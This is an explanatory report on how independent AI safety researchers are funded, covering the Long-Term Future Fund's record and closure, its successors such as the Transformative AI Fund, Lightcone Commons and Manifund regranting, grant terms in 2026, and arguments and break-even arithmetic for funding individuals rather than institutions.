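# Funding AI safety research through independent researchers: tradeoffs and track record

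## What does it mean to fund an independent AI safety researcher?

AI safety research is work on keeping advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. Some of it is technical, such as experiments on language models or mathematical theories of goal-directed systems, and some concerns law and policy. Most people who do it work for universities, AI companies, government institutes or research nonprofits, but a minority have no employer. Since 2017, a few philanthropic funds have paid these independent researchers through small grants, usually from a few thousand to tens of thousands of dollars and at most about $150,000. A grant most often supports one person for three to twelve months.

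People define AI safety research differently. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a 2022 headcount from the Effective Altruism Forum, covers only work meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. It leaves out the safety of self-driving cars and bias in today's systems. Research on existential risk has few natural buyers, because the benefit, if it comes, is spread over everyone and may be years away. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* argues more generally that philanthropists are well placed to back unproven ideas that appeal to almost nobody, because they don't have to justify spending to voters, as governments do, or satisfy shareholders, as businesses do.

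Companies and governments now pay for a good deal of safety research too. Philanthropy still funds much of the work outside the companies, and a handful of donors dominate it. Manifund (2026) describes Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, as the biggest funder in the field "by far", and reports that it made 189 grants for work on advanced AI in 2025, worth $324.3 million. The average was about $1.7 million, more than ten times the ceiling of a small grant, and Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than through applications. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), most of the other large donors are also long-established, and the OpenAI Foundation is the main newcomer. Someone with no employer who wants to live on grants therefore has only a few potential funders.

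### Two meanings of "independent"

The word "independent" is ambiguous here because funders use it both for people without an employer and for anyone who works outside the AI companies. The second sense includes salaried professors with tenure and research organisations with a payroll. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, describes itself as an "independent nonprofit" on its *Funders* page, but its staff don't rely on successive six-month stipends. The same page lists a single gift of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

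OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, a February 2026 announcement, shows that "independent" can mean outside the large AI companies without meaning working alone. (Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend.) The company committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set up. OpenAI argued that the large AI companies are well placed for research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, but have no advantage in many other kinds of inquiry. It also wanted people elsewhere to work on theories that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped improving as expected. These reasons for funding people outside the companies apply equally to a university department and to a person working alone.

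Much of that money can go to universities and organisations. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states as a general rule that applicants "must be affiliated" with an academic institution, a research body, a nonprofit or a company. AISI's *How to apply* page is less strict. It also allows an "independent team" and mentions "independent researcher" as one possible status of an applicant, so a person without an employer may have been eligible. But the first-round total on AISI's *The Alignment Project* page, over £27 million for more than 60 projects, does not measure support for such people.

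In this report, an independent researcher is a person who does research without being on the staff of any institution, and who lives on grants, savings or other work. This definition concerns only employment, so they may follow a mentor's agenda rather than their own, and may take money that originally came from an AI company. The Alignment Project's backers, for example, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

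It is hard to say how many independent researchers there are, because no dated count of them alone seems to exist. The closest is the 2022 headcount, which put the whole field at about 400 full-time researchers, 300 of them technical. It first listed independent researchers separately, but a commenter pointed out that several of the most active writers on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, worked at organisations already on the list and so were counted twice. The revised version uses a manual check of everyone who had posted on the forum in roughly the previous six months, and puts about 80 people under "Other". That group combines independent researchers with academics and participants in training programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors. It also omits anyone who worked alone and never posted on the forum. The figure is now four years old and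 supports little more than a guess that independent researchers numbered in the tens in 2022, not the hundreds.

### One researcher's account of the work

John Wentworth, who works on alignment and the theory of agency (roughly, what it takes for something to act towards goals), described living on grants in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He was 29, set his own research agenda and expected to make about $90,000 that year. A grant application took him about a day, and he typically heard back in about a month. He published most of his work on LessWrong, a discussion site closely tied to the Alignment Forum, rather than in journals. Several of his grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled charitable fund that he then rated the best funder for this sort of work. The fund announced its closure in 2026.

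Wentworth uses "independent" to mean self-employment "and everything that goes with it". Nobody assigns the researcher a problem or tells them when to drop one. He adds that independent researchers also tend to have no ready-made agenda to follow, and he distinguishes his own path from that of people who are technically self-employed but work under a mentor or alongside an organisation. He considers this freedom a large benefit for the right sort of person. But researchers in the field share few assumptions, so anyone with an unusual approach has to spend a lot of effort explaining it, both to get useful criticism and to get paid.

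The single day per application covers writing the form. Wentworth says applicants first need to read what others have tried, work out a strategy, publish a few posts and perhaps revise after feedback. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things over the following year and received his first grant in late 2019. He guesses that someone with his background who knew from the start where they were heading would need a few months. Anyone taking this route has to fund those months before a grant arrives.

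This is one successful researcher's report, and he wrote it to encourage others to follow him. He had won repeated grants and knew some of the people who made the decisions. By his account, the fund was also complaining at the time that it had too few good projects to fund. Applicants whom the fund turned down, or who got one grant and then nothing, would describe the same system differently. The $90,000 is also not quite comparable with a salary, since self-employed people generally have to arrange their own insurance and pension and risk gaps between grants. Still, the account shows that by 2021 a person could make a decent living this way, with very little paperwork.

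### What a small grant buys

Funders use small grants to pay for a research project, a person's time, a career transition or the first months of an organisation. These grants can look identical from the outside (for example, one person, six months and $40,000), but a sensible funder would judge each type differently.

A grant can fund a specific project, such as an experiment on whether a technique can detect lying in language models. The grant succeeds if it produces a result that other researchers can check and use, including a clear negative result. It hardly matters for this purpose whether the researcher stays in the field afterwards.

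Paying for a person's time relies more on their judgement, and it suits Wentworth's way of working better. A researcher who sets their own agenda may find by the third month that the plan in the application is hopeless, and dropping it may be the best decision they make all year. A funder who judged the final report against the original proposal would then penalise the behaviour they wanted. The better test is whether all the work the person did over the period, including work that only produced results later, was worth a year's pay.

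A career-transition grant pays someone to learn the field and try it out, and is meant more to shape their later career than to produce results. For example, a physicist might get four months of living costs to study machine learning and repeat a published experiment. If she publishes nothing but is doing good safety research at a government institute two years later, the grant has succeeded. She might also discover that she dislikes the work and go back to physics. A funder who counted only the people who stayed would record that as a failure, even though she and the funder needed only four months of funding to find out.

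The last case is an organisation that barely exists yet. A 2025 notice, *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, advertised Alignment Project money to founders, starting from a "$100k pre-seed" (a start-up's first investment). This gives a founder enough time to recruit a colleague and find a larger funder. Research output in the first six months is a poor guide to whether the funding succeeded, so evaluators have to check later whether the organisation survived and did good work.

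When a career-transition or start-up grant succeeds, the grantee often stops being independent, either by taking a job or by becoming an employer. Anyone who looks only at people who are still independent will therefore miss many of the successes. Those who remain independent include both researchers who chose to stay on their own and researchers whom nobody hired.

Many grants also serve more than one purpose. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a list from the Long-Term Future Fund, includes a six-month stipend to continue independent AI safety research on temporal understanding and the detection of deception. The stipend funds partly a project and partly a person's time, and it might also be a step towards a job. This overlap does no harm when the fund decides whether to pay, but it makes the grant hard to evaluate. A reviewer who picks the purpose afterwards can nearly always find one that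 the grant fulfilled. If the grantee didn't get a job, for example, the reviewer may be able to point to a paper or, failing that, to what the grantee learned. A success rate therefore means little unless the funder wrote down each grant's purpose before paying.

### How funders think about the value of a grant

Hits-based giving means accepting that most grants will achieve little, because a few large successes are expected to make up for the rest. In Coefficient Giving's example, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is worth the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 90% chance of preventing none, because the expected number of deaths prevented is 500 in both cases. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2016 that it was open to funding work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough.

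This reasoning could be used to excuse any failure. Coefficient Giving tries to limit that risk by asking grantees for clear goals, and says it does not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. It also suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to lean towards safer grants. It says it funds individual researchers with speculative ideas, among other things. But the successes it describes at length involved a university laboratory, the movement for more house-building and campaign groups for farm animals, so they are weak evidence about funding individuals.

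Hits-based giving also makes it hard to judge a fund by its record while the fund is small. Suppose, for illustration, that one small grant in fifty leads to something important. A fund that has made thirty grants then has a 55% chance of having no such success (0.98 to the power of 30), even if its managers choose well. After 800 grants it should have about sixteen, and having none would be strong evidence that the approach doesn't work.

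Counterfactual impact is the difference a grant made compared with what would have happened without it. If a researcher would have written the same paper while living on savings, the grant spared them some hardship but added nothing to the research. Some funders write counterfactual impact into their terms. In a call for the AISI Challenge Fund, another British government scheme, AISI asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The question matters most for career-transition grants. If the physicist would have moved into the field six months later anyway, the grant added six months of work in the field, not a whole career. If she gave up a job where she would have done equally useful work, it may have added nothing. No one can observe what would have happened otherwise, so any estimate relies on a guess, often the grantee's own.

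Finally, the marginal grant is the one a fund would make with its next dollar. If a fund can already afford its twenty best applications, a new donor pays for the twenty-first. *The Grant Decision Boundary* illustrates this for donors with lightly fictionalised versions of applications that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly accepted or rejected over six months. It explains that more donations would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. The six-month stipend for independent research was one of these examples. Grants like this are among the first a fund cuts when donations fall and among the first it restores when they recover.

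The value of a fund's marginal grants usually matters more to a donor than the fund's average, which one very successful early grant can raise for years. If successes are as hard to predict as defenders of hits-based giving say, some should come from applications that were only just approved, and the gap between the best grants and the marginal ones may be smaller than the fund managers' scores suggest. To find out, a fund would have to keep those scores and compare them with what the grantees went on to do.

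## Who gives these grants, and on what terms?

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund was the largest open fund for independent AI safety researchers until August 2026. It was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking programme that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Donors paid into a common pool, anyone could apply, and a few fund managers chose which applications to support. The fund started in 2017, when few others were making grants in AI safety, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026) by Caleb Parikh, the fund's last head.

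Under its first manager the fund made few grants, mostly to established organisations. From late 2018 it made many speculative grants to individuals. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) records an early round of this kind, in which 21 grantees received $875,150. The managers had kept applications open for about a month when an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived, and they reopened the round for two more weeks. The donation equalled about four-fifths of what they paid out, so the number of people the fund could support that spring depended heavily on one donor.

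The fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million by the time it closed, according to its parent organisation. That is about $43,000 a grant, almost the same as the average in early 2019. A grant of that size would have covered about half of the $90,000 Wentworth expected to make in 2021.

The fund's managers describe its busiest years in a payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They made 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, about 40% of all the grants the fund ever made. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The managers accepted 37% of applications, or half if we exclude those they rejected without a full evaluation. The median response time was 29 days, close to the month that Wentworth had reported.

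The fund's lifetime total of $35 million is an upper limit on what it spent on independent AI safety research, and the true figure is probably a good deal lower. The total includes $316,000 for the training programme SERI MATS, $200,000 for three founders who were building a forecasting website, and grants for meetups of a blog's readers and for advice on how the United States should regulate prediction markets. Part of the record is also private, because 52 grantees in the 2022–23 period, about one in six, asked the managers not to publish reports on their grants.

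### What the fund paid, and how steadily

The fund had no fixed pay scale, but one manager, Oliver Habryka, had a rule of thumb of taking what a person would earn in industry and subtracting 30%. He wanted pay high enough that talented people wouldn't all leave for companies, but low enough that the grants didn't attract people who were mainly after easy money with little supervision. He also thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than employees, to cover costs an employer would otherwise pay.

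Some people relied on the fund for part of their income for years. Alexander Turner, who works on alignment, received $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021, and $31,500 in 2022 to top up a fellowship at a university research centre. In 2023 a team of five that he led received $115,411, and the managers then approved $220,000 to support him for a full year. That last sum is well above the usual ceiling for a small grant and more than seven times his first grant, which suggests that the fund would give more to someone whose work it had come to respect.

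Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, received $100,000 from the fund to cover half of her stipend for two years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, paid the other half. Two years of support is unusually secure for this kind of funding.

For most applicants, the chance of getting a grant depended on when they applied as well as what they proposed. Money for such projects became scarcer in late 2022, around the time the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its founders' donations ended, so the managers raised their bar for funding. Bergal and colleagues estimate that, if the managers' numerical ratings were consistent, the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year.

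By July 2023 the fund was spending about $1 million a month and had slightly less than $1 million in reserve. Until it could raise more, it paused roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that had met its standard for funding, and the researchers who had applied for them still had no income. An employer can usually keep paying its staff through a bad quarter, but the fund's shortage affected individual applicants within months.

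The fund also relied on one large donor, Open Philanthropy, which provided about 45% of its money in 2022. The fund's chair at the time, Asya Bergal, also worked there. The two organisations were trying to become more separate, and Open Philanthropy agreed to match small donors' gifts to the fund two to one for six months, up to $3.5 million, which gave the fund a reason to seek more donors.

### Why the fund closed

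The closure dates from 11 August 2026. EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) lists the closing announcement and a successor's launch on the same morning.

The fund closed even though it still held about $3.7 million, roughly four times its reserves in July 2023. Parikh, who stresses that he is speaking for himself, gives several reasons. Other funders now run large programmes for technical safety research, career transitions and policy work, so the fund was no longer one of the few places to apply. The managers had also found work they thought was more valuable than reading applications. Some of the grants Parikh most wanted to make, including grants to individuals, took a lot of legal work and carried risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds.

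The managers' wish to do something else probably explains more than the arrival of other funders does. Parikh wanted to preserve a well-known place where individuals with early projects can apply at any time and without an introduction, and he set aside money to help a new fund provide it. There would have been little need for this if the other programmes already did that job well.

That wish reflects Parikh's belief that full-time grantmakers find it hard to develop deep views of their own, because they have little contact with technical work and have to keep asking others for information. The fund had instead relied on people who spent most of their week on research, policy or running organisations and assessed applications on the side. Parikh accepts that small grants in particular benefit from dedicated staff. A fund that processes hundreds of applications needs someone to answer them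 promptly, and part-time experts with attractive alternatives may not want to do this for years.

Parikh argues against giving the old name to a new team, as EA Funds could have done, because the fund's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people and a new team would start with a reputation it hadn't earned. This reasoning is fair to donors, but it also implies that nine years of results are rather weak evidence about the funds applicants can now turn to.

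The managers gave about $0.9 million of the balance to the new fund as a seed grant. They kept control of the remaining $2.8 million or so for existing applicants and other projects within the old fund's scope. They planned to distribute most of that money through a platform called Lightcone Commons.

### The Transformative AI Fund

The successor at EA Funds makes grants to individuals, new organisations and existing organisations that are starting something new. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the typical grant is $10,000 to $150,000, and grants will rarely exceed $300,000. Applications are always open. Most of the money is for reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and the fund will support work on biosecurity or nuclear weapons only where it overlaps with AI.

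The written terms suit an independent researcher about as well as the old ones did, but EA Funds now puts more emphasis on starting organisations. It argues that the field has built plenty of courses and fellowships to develop people, and has done less to start the organisations that would employ them. It expects that some pilots will happen only if they get a first grant of $25,000. A researcher who wants a third year of stipend to keep working alone is still eligible, but fits these priorities less well than someone who wants to found a research group.

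The new fund also takes the opposite side from Parikh on staffing. Lowe Lundin runs it full time and plans to have an associate work with him. Its founders say that fast, reliable answers are one of their main aims, but they have not committed to a response time. They plan to publish quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, and have asked people to judge the fund by those. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, a guide for donors, lists the fund but does not recommend it, because Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated it. The fund's starting balance of about $1 million would cover roughly 23 grants of its predecessor's average size.

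### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons is more a marketplace than a fund. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, launched it in 2026 under Habryka, a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. Applicants submit one form, and several funders can pay for the same project. It uses the S-Process, in which evaluators rank projects and each funder chooses how far to follow each evaluator. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* reports that earlier versions of this software have distributed over $100 million.

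Individuals can apply from most countries, though Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* warns that sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible. It also promises fiscal sponsorship to applicants whose work counts as charitable, which lets them receive money from funders who can only give to charity. The form has four required parts (what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and logistics), and applicants can keep editing it after they submit.

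Funders pay fees on top of their grants, 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow. An evaluator who steers $1 million in grants therefore earns $20,000. The evaluators' fee pays for expert time that most small funds have had to get cheaply. It also rewards evaluators for attracting money whether or not the grants turn out well, although funders who dislike the results can follow someone else next time.

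For applicants without a salary, the timetable may be the biggest change. Applications for the first round closed on 22 August 2026, with recommendations expected by 22 October and payment about a month later. Anyone who applied just after the deadline would be considered in the next round and hear in late January 2027. The wait for an answer is between two and five months, compared with a median of 29 days at the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022–23.

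Lightcone Commons has a faster route that may make up for this. Funders can give chosen people a budget to spend immediately on grants. If the next round supports the same project, the first part of that money pays back the person's budget. Habryka aims eventually to get most successful applicants at least part of their money within one or two weeks, but he said such grants would be limited in the first round.

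In the launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka forecast about $20 million in grants for that round. This covered every kind of recipient, including charities and companies, not just people working alone. The backers included Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose donations Coefficient Giving has long handled. The platform had published the round's results by mid-November 2026.

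The Long-Term Future Fund planned to put about $2 million into this first round, with its former managers among the evaluators. Lightcone waived its fees on that money to avoid a perceived conflict of interest. A reader who commented on Parikh's announcement welcomed the waiver but thought it missed the larger problem, which is that in a field this small, evaluators will often be friends or former colleagues of the people they fund. The old fund had the same problem, and moving the decision to a new platform with some of the same people does little to change it.

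### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a funding website, makes some of its grants through regranting. It gives individual experts a budget each, usually of $100,000 or more, which they can grant without a committee's approval. Manifund hopes these regrantors will find small projects through their own contacts and start them off with $5,000 to $50,000. When speed matters, it can pay a grantee within a week of the regrantor's recommendation.

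Most regrantors have full-time jobs in the field. The 2025 group included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Joel Becker of METR (the last two test AI systems for dangerous behaviour or abilities). Manifund mostly avoids choosing people who already make grants for a living, since they have other ways to get a project funded. In this respect the programme follows the model that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers valued, but it takes much less of each person's time.

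Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports that the programme had given $5.1 million by mid-2026, in 331 grants to 201 projects. The average grant was about $15,000, roughly a third of the Long-Term Future Fund's. Several regrantors often support the same project, so the average project received about $25,000.

In the cycle that ran from April 2025 to June 2026, Manifund's regrantors made 146 grants totaling about $2.0 million, but the money was spread unevenly. Half of the grants were for about $6,000 or less, and some paid for little more than a conference ticket. Ten grants of $50,000 or more accounted for about 43% of the money.

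The largest sums went to organisations. Forethought, which studies how society might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors. Lyptus Research, a young safety group in Sydney, received $150,000. Lightcone Infrastructure received $135,000, and Apart Research, which runs a global training and research programme, received $115,000. Together, these four organisations received nearly two-fifths of the cycle's money.

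The amount that went to individuals is harder to determine because Manifund lists grants by project title. Twelve grants, worth about $115,000 or 6% of the total, have titles that plainly describe one person's pay, career or travel, such as "General Career Support" or three months of full-time work on a piece of software. This count misses independent researchers whose projects have technical titles. Adding every research project whose title names no organisation raises the share to roughly a quarter, but that includes teams and perhaps some people with jobs. The true share probably lies between these two figures, which would mean that most of the money went to organisations and group projects.

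This doesn't show that regrantors prefer organisations person for person, because an organisation has several salaries to pay and so asks for more. But a remark by Hobbhahn suggests that good individual grants can be hard to find even for someone who wants to make them. He had meant to use his budget for "individuals working on scheming research", which studies AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals. In December 2025 he instead gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, to Lightcone Infrastructure. He might have found too few promising people, or he might have lacked the time alongside his job to look for them, which takes much more effort than backing a familiar organisation.

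Regrantors can invite people to apply, which a fund that waits for applications can't easily do. Nanda made his largest grant, $200,000 to Forethought, after asking it to apply. Independent researchers could benefit in the same way, but those whom no regrantor knows would have to get noticed first.

### Larger funders

The bigger philanthropic programmes are mostly of marginal importance to independent researchers. The S-Process developed at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In a round in late 2023, six people advised two funders on grants: Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Applicants have usually needed a smaller "speculation grant" from someone with a personal budget before the evaluators would consider them in the main round, though the evaluators can now make exceptions. The requirement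 is awkward for newcomers, and Habryka chose not to carry it over to Lightcone Commons.

Coefficient Giving's AI fund page, *Navigating Transformative AI*, counted more than 570 grants in late 2025, but that total doesn't show how many went to individuals. The funder's newest offer, Project Tailwind, is for founders, so an independent researcher could apply only by becoming an employer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 blog post, it offers up to $2 million to develop an idea for an AI safety organisation and up to $20 million to build it at scale. The $2 million limit is about 47 times the average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

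The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is also designed for larger projects, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million each. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports £27 million in funding. If all of that went to the first cohort, the average grant would be about £450,000, which would normally pay for a team for a year or more.

AI companies sometimes give computing power instead of money. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models, to people who study the safety of open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download). The credits could let someone who already has a stipend run an experiment they couldn't otherwise afford. They don't cover living costs such as rent, so they can only supplement the other grants.

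Several of these sources could shrink at once. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, a Manifund regrantor, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI, and the field increasingly looks to employees of AI companies for new donations. One person he consulted cited an AI model's 10% estimate of the chance of such a crash and would have guessed higher. These are guesses, but the shortage of 2022–23 began with the failure of one major donor, and the additional places where independent researchers can now apply don't necessarily draw on more independent sources of money.

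### Terms in 2026

The table lists the terms that matter most to someone choosing where to apply. Manifund's regrantors each set their own grant sizes, so the table shows what they paid in the latest cycle.

| Funder | Grant size | Who can apply | Who decides | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund (EA Funds) | Typically $10,000–$150,000, rarely above $300,000 | Individuals, new organisations, existing organisations with a new project | Full-time fund staff | Always open; no response time promised yet |
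| Lightcone Commons, quarterly rounds | No fixed range | Individuals, charities and companies in most countries | Each funder, usually following chosen evaluators | Two to five months for an answer, then about a month for payment |
| Lightcone Commons, direct grants | Depends on the grantor's budget | As above | One person with a budget | Goal of one to two weeks in later rounds |
| Manifund regranting | Half at about $6,000 or less; largest $200,000 | Individuals and organisations | One regrantor | Can pay within a week of the recommendation |
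| Alignment Project (UK AISI) | £50,000–£1 million | Mainly people with an institution; some room for independent teams | The institute | Funding rounds |

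## Why pay an individual rather than an institution?

A funder can usually pay an institution more easily than a person, because the institution already has a legal identity, accounts and someone in charge of the money. The legal work on grants to individuals was one of Parikh's reasons for closing the Long-Term Future Fund. Funders and donors have offered five main arguments for funding individuals anyway. Some of these are really arguments for funding projects early, whether the money goes to a person or an institution.

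### Research that no institution would host

Universities, companies and nonprofits mostly hire people whose work fits their plans. When OpenAI announced its gift to The Alignment Project, it argued that the field also needs people to explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap". Coefficient Giving argues that decisions requiring compromise between many people tend to be reasonable but filter out unusual proposals. Institutions might therefore miss good ideas that an individual could pursue after convincing only a funder.

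This argument holds only if some of the ideas that no institution will host are good and a funder can recognise them. Institutions also reject ideas because they are bad, so the rejected ones are probably worse on average than those accepted. The funder therefore has to be better than the institutions at spotting the exceptions. Parikh's doubts about full-time grantmakers apply here, because people without deep knowledge of an area struggle to back promising ideas that are overlooked or "low status".

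EA Funds hopes to find such ideas by taking applications from anyone. It expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have known to ask for. It could test this by recording, before it sees any results, which applications came as a surprise. Someone still has to judge the ideas that come in.

The argument also works only for research that one person can do. Developing a mathematical theory of agents mainly takes time, whereas many experiments need the newest models or a lot of computing power. Institutions could also host plenty of unusual work. The Alignment Project, for example, covers computational complexity, game theory and cryptography, and universities employ specialists in all three. OpenAI's reasoning therefore supports many separate groups with different assumptions. An independent researcher adds to that variety by pursuing something the groups neglect,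 but adds much less by following the agenda of a mentor at an AI company.

### Money before the next job offer

EA Funds worries that applicants who wait too long for an answer will choose something safer, such as a PhD or a secure job that may do less good. A quick grant can prevent this. In October 2023 Joel Becker, one of Manifund's regrantors, gave Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. The grant let Long do the research instead of applying for jobs.

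But a researcher might have been just as useful in the job they would otherwise have taken. A good one may do more for AI safety at a government institute than on a stipend. A six-month grant may also only postpone the choice between independent research and a job. Someone new to the field may need a year of study before they can do a project well, and a funder who pays for one project at a time is in effect asking them to leave a career, do the project and then return to that career.

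Manifund makes a more ambitious case for speed in *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026). It cites *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its research. Manifund infers that helping a safety project start three months earlier is "really valuable". But the length of a company's lead has little to do with the value of an earlier start. In that scenario, starting three months earlier matters if the project's results would otherwise have come just too late and the company uses them.

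How quickly a grant is approved depends mostly on the funder, and institutions can benefit from speed too. Coefficient Giving once took a grant from proposal to approval in three days. But delays tend to hurt individuals more, because an organisation can often cover a late payment from reserves or other donors, while a person without savings has to find work.

The open funds can't yet promise this speed. EA Funds warns that it will respond more slowly during the new fund's first months, and Lightcone Commons' quarterly rounds take months, so someone with a job offer that expires in three weeks needs a regrantor.

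### A cheap trial of a person

Coefficient Giving writes that one of its most consistent findings is that past performance predicts future results. This is a problem for newcomers, who have no track record. A small grant gives them six months to start building one, and the funder risks much less than an employer who hires them for years.

Suppose that one applicant in five would justify $300,000 of longer-term support, and that nobody can tell which one from the application. Backing all five costs $1.5 million and yields one good researcher. Giving each a $43,000 trial first, then backing only the one who does well, costs $515,000.

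That calculation assumes the trial is always right. If it misses a third of the good people and passes a quarter of the others, the average cost of finding and backing one good researcher rises to about $1.07 million. The trial is still worth running, but it saves less than half as much. Errors this large are quite possible, because research often takes longer than six months to show results, and a person who struggles alone might do well with colleagues.

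Later funders also have to learn how the trial went. Manifund publishes its regrantors' reasons for each grant, and believes that early comments from Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd helped Timaeus, a research group, raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting*, Gavin Leech's *Shallow review of AI safety 2024* began with $8,000 from Neel Nanda, and Austin Chen's mention of it in an Effective Altruism Forum post then led Coefficient Giving to pay for the rest.

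In both cases the later funder may have relied on a respected person's endorsement as much as on the work itself. An endorsement is useful if the endorser has good judgement, but it is a different kind of evidence from the results of a six-month trial, and it mostly helps people whom a well-known researcher has already noticed.

### Organisations as the scarce resource

EA Funds emphasises founders because it expects far more money to reach AI safety over the coming years, and too few organisations to spend it. A potential founder has to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job, so reliable early money should lead more people to try starting an organisation. Many large funders don't make such small early grants.

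New organisations also take time to build, so EA Funds wants to start now. It cites Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who argues that the next 12 to 18 months will have an outsized effect on whether the field grows large enough in time.

The argument depends on a supply of good founders, which is doubtful. EA Funds concedes that they are hard to find and that it can't "conjure" them. Making it less risky to start a project should produce more attempts, but the additional founders will be people whom the old risks put off. Some may be excellent but have children or a mortgage. Others may have held back because their idea was weak. EA Funds is using this argument to raise money but has given no figures on how such founders fare.

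Parikh doesn't think evaluators' time is the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He cares more about whether people in the field notice and act on important considerations that others underrate. Another ten organisations built around popular ideas would do little to help with this, while an independent researcher with an odd idea might do more, even if they never hire anyone.

Manifund also argues for seeding new groups. It values its regrantors' 2023 grant of $143,000 to Timaeus at 53 times that amount. The estimate is based on how much money Timaeus and its successor later raised, so it measures success with funders and provides little direct evidence about the research.

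If organisations are what the field lacks, a fund should choose the applicant who plans to recruit colleagues over an equally able one who wants to keep working alone.

### Overheads and drift

Some donors argue that people are usually better recipients than organisations. An organisation has to register, keep accounts, rent an office and make itself visible to donors, while a person can spend nearly all the money on the work. Nonprofits also lack the feedback that businesses get from customers, so one with vague aims can become inefficient or drift from its purpose without anyone stopping it. A donor who picks a capable person can trust them to choose the problem as well as solve it.

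Other donors dispute nearly every step of this argument. The donor saves less on overheads if the grant includes the extra 20% to 40% that Habryka recommended for self-employed people. At 30%, someone who would earn $60,000 in a job needs a grant of $78,000, so the donor saves money only if the employer's overhead for that person would have exceeded $18,000. The funder also takes on some of the administration, as the Long-Term Future Fund found.

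Paying an individual doesn't supply the missing feedback either, because someone who works alone on AI safety has no customers and probably has fewer colleagues to point out mistakes. An organisation can replace a researcher who leaves, whereas a project that depends on one grantee may end if that person stops. This advantage matters less when the researcher has a skill that nobody else could supply.

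The two sides disagree most about how easily a donor can judge people. Supporters think an hour or less is often enough to see how promising someone is. Critics reply that picking exceptional individuals is error-prone, and that a donor with a few hours a week will find it far easier to choose a decent organisation.

A person who works in the field and has known a researcher for years has information that a stranger can't get from a form. Manifund relies on this when it claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, since most specialists know of a few good opportunities that others have missed. But personal knowledge also leads to favouritism, and researchers who don't know a donor lose out.

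Some people in the field believe AI companies have turned safety researchers into ordinary developers of more capable systems, and that universities push researchers to chase prestige. Others believe most people do worse research on their own.

### What a success has to be worth

All five arguments allow for many failures, so a funder needs to know how valuable the successes must be. If a grant costs *c* on average, a share *p* of grants succeed and the rest yield nothing, the portfolio breaks even when each success does as much good as *c* divided by *p* would have done in the funder's next-best use. The table applies this formula to the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant of about $43,000.

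| Share of grants that succeed | Value each success needs | Chance of no success in 20 grants | Chance of no success in 50 grants | Expected successes in 820 grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $430,000 | 12% | 0.5% | 82 |
| 1 in 50 | $2.15 million | 67% | 36% | 16 |
| 1 in 200 | $8.6 million | 90% | 78% | 4 |

These sums are easier to judge as years of work. Suppose a funder is willing to pay $200,000 for a year of good safety research. If one grant in 50 succeeds, each success has to add nearly 11 years of such research that wouldn't otherwise have happened. That is plausible for a grant that brings a talented person into the field permanently. If only one in 200 succeeds, each success has to add 43 years, a whole career. A successful grant would then need to start a productive organisation or lead to an unusually important result.

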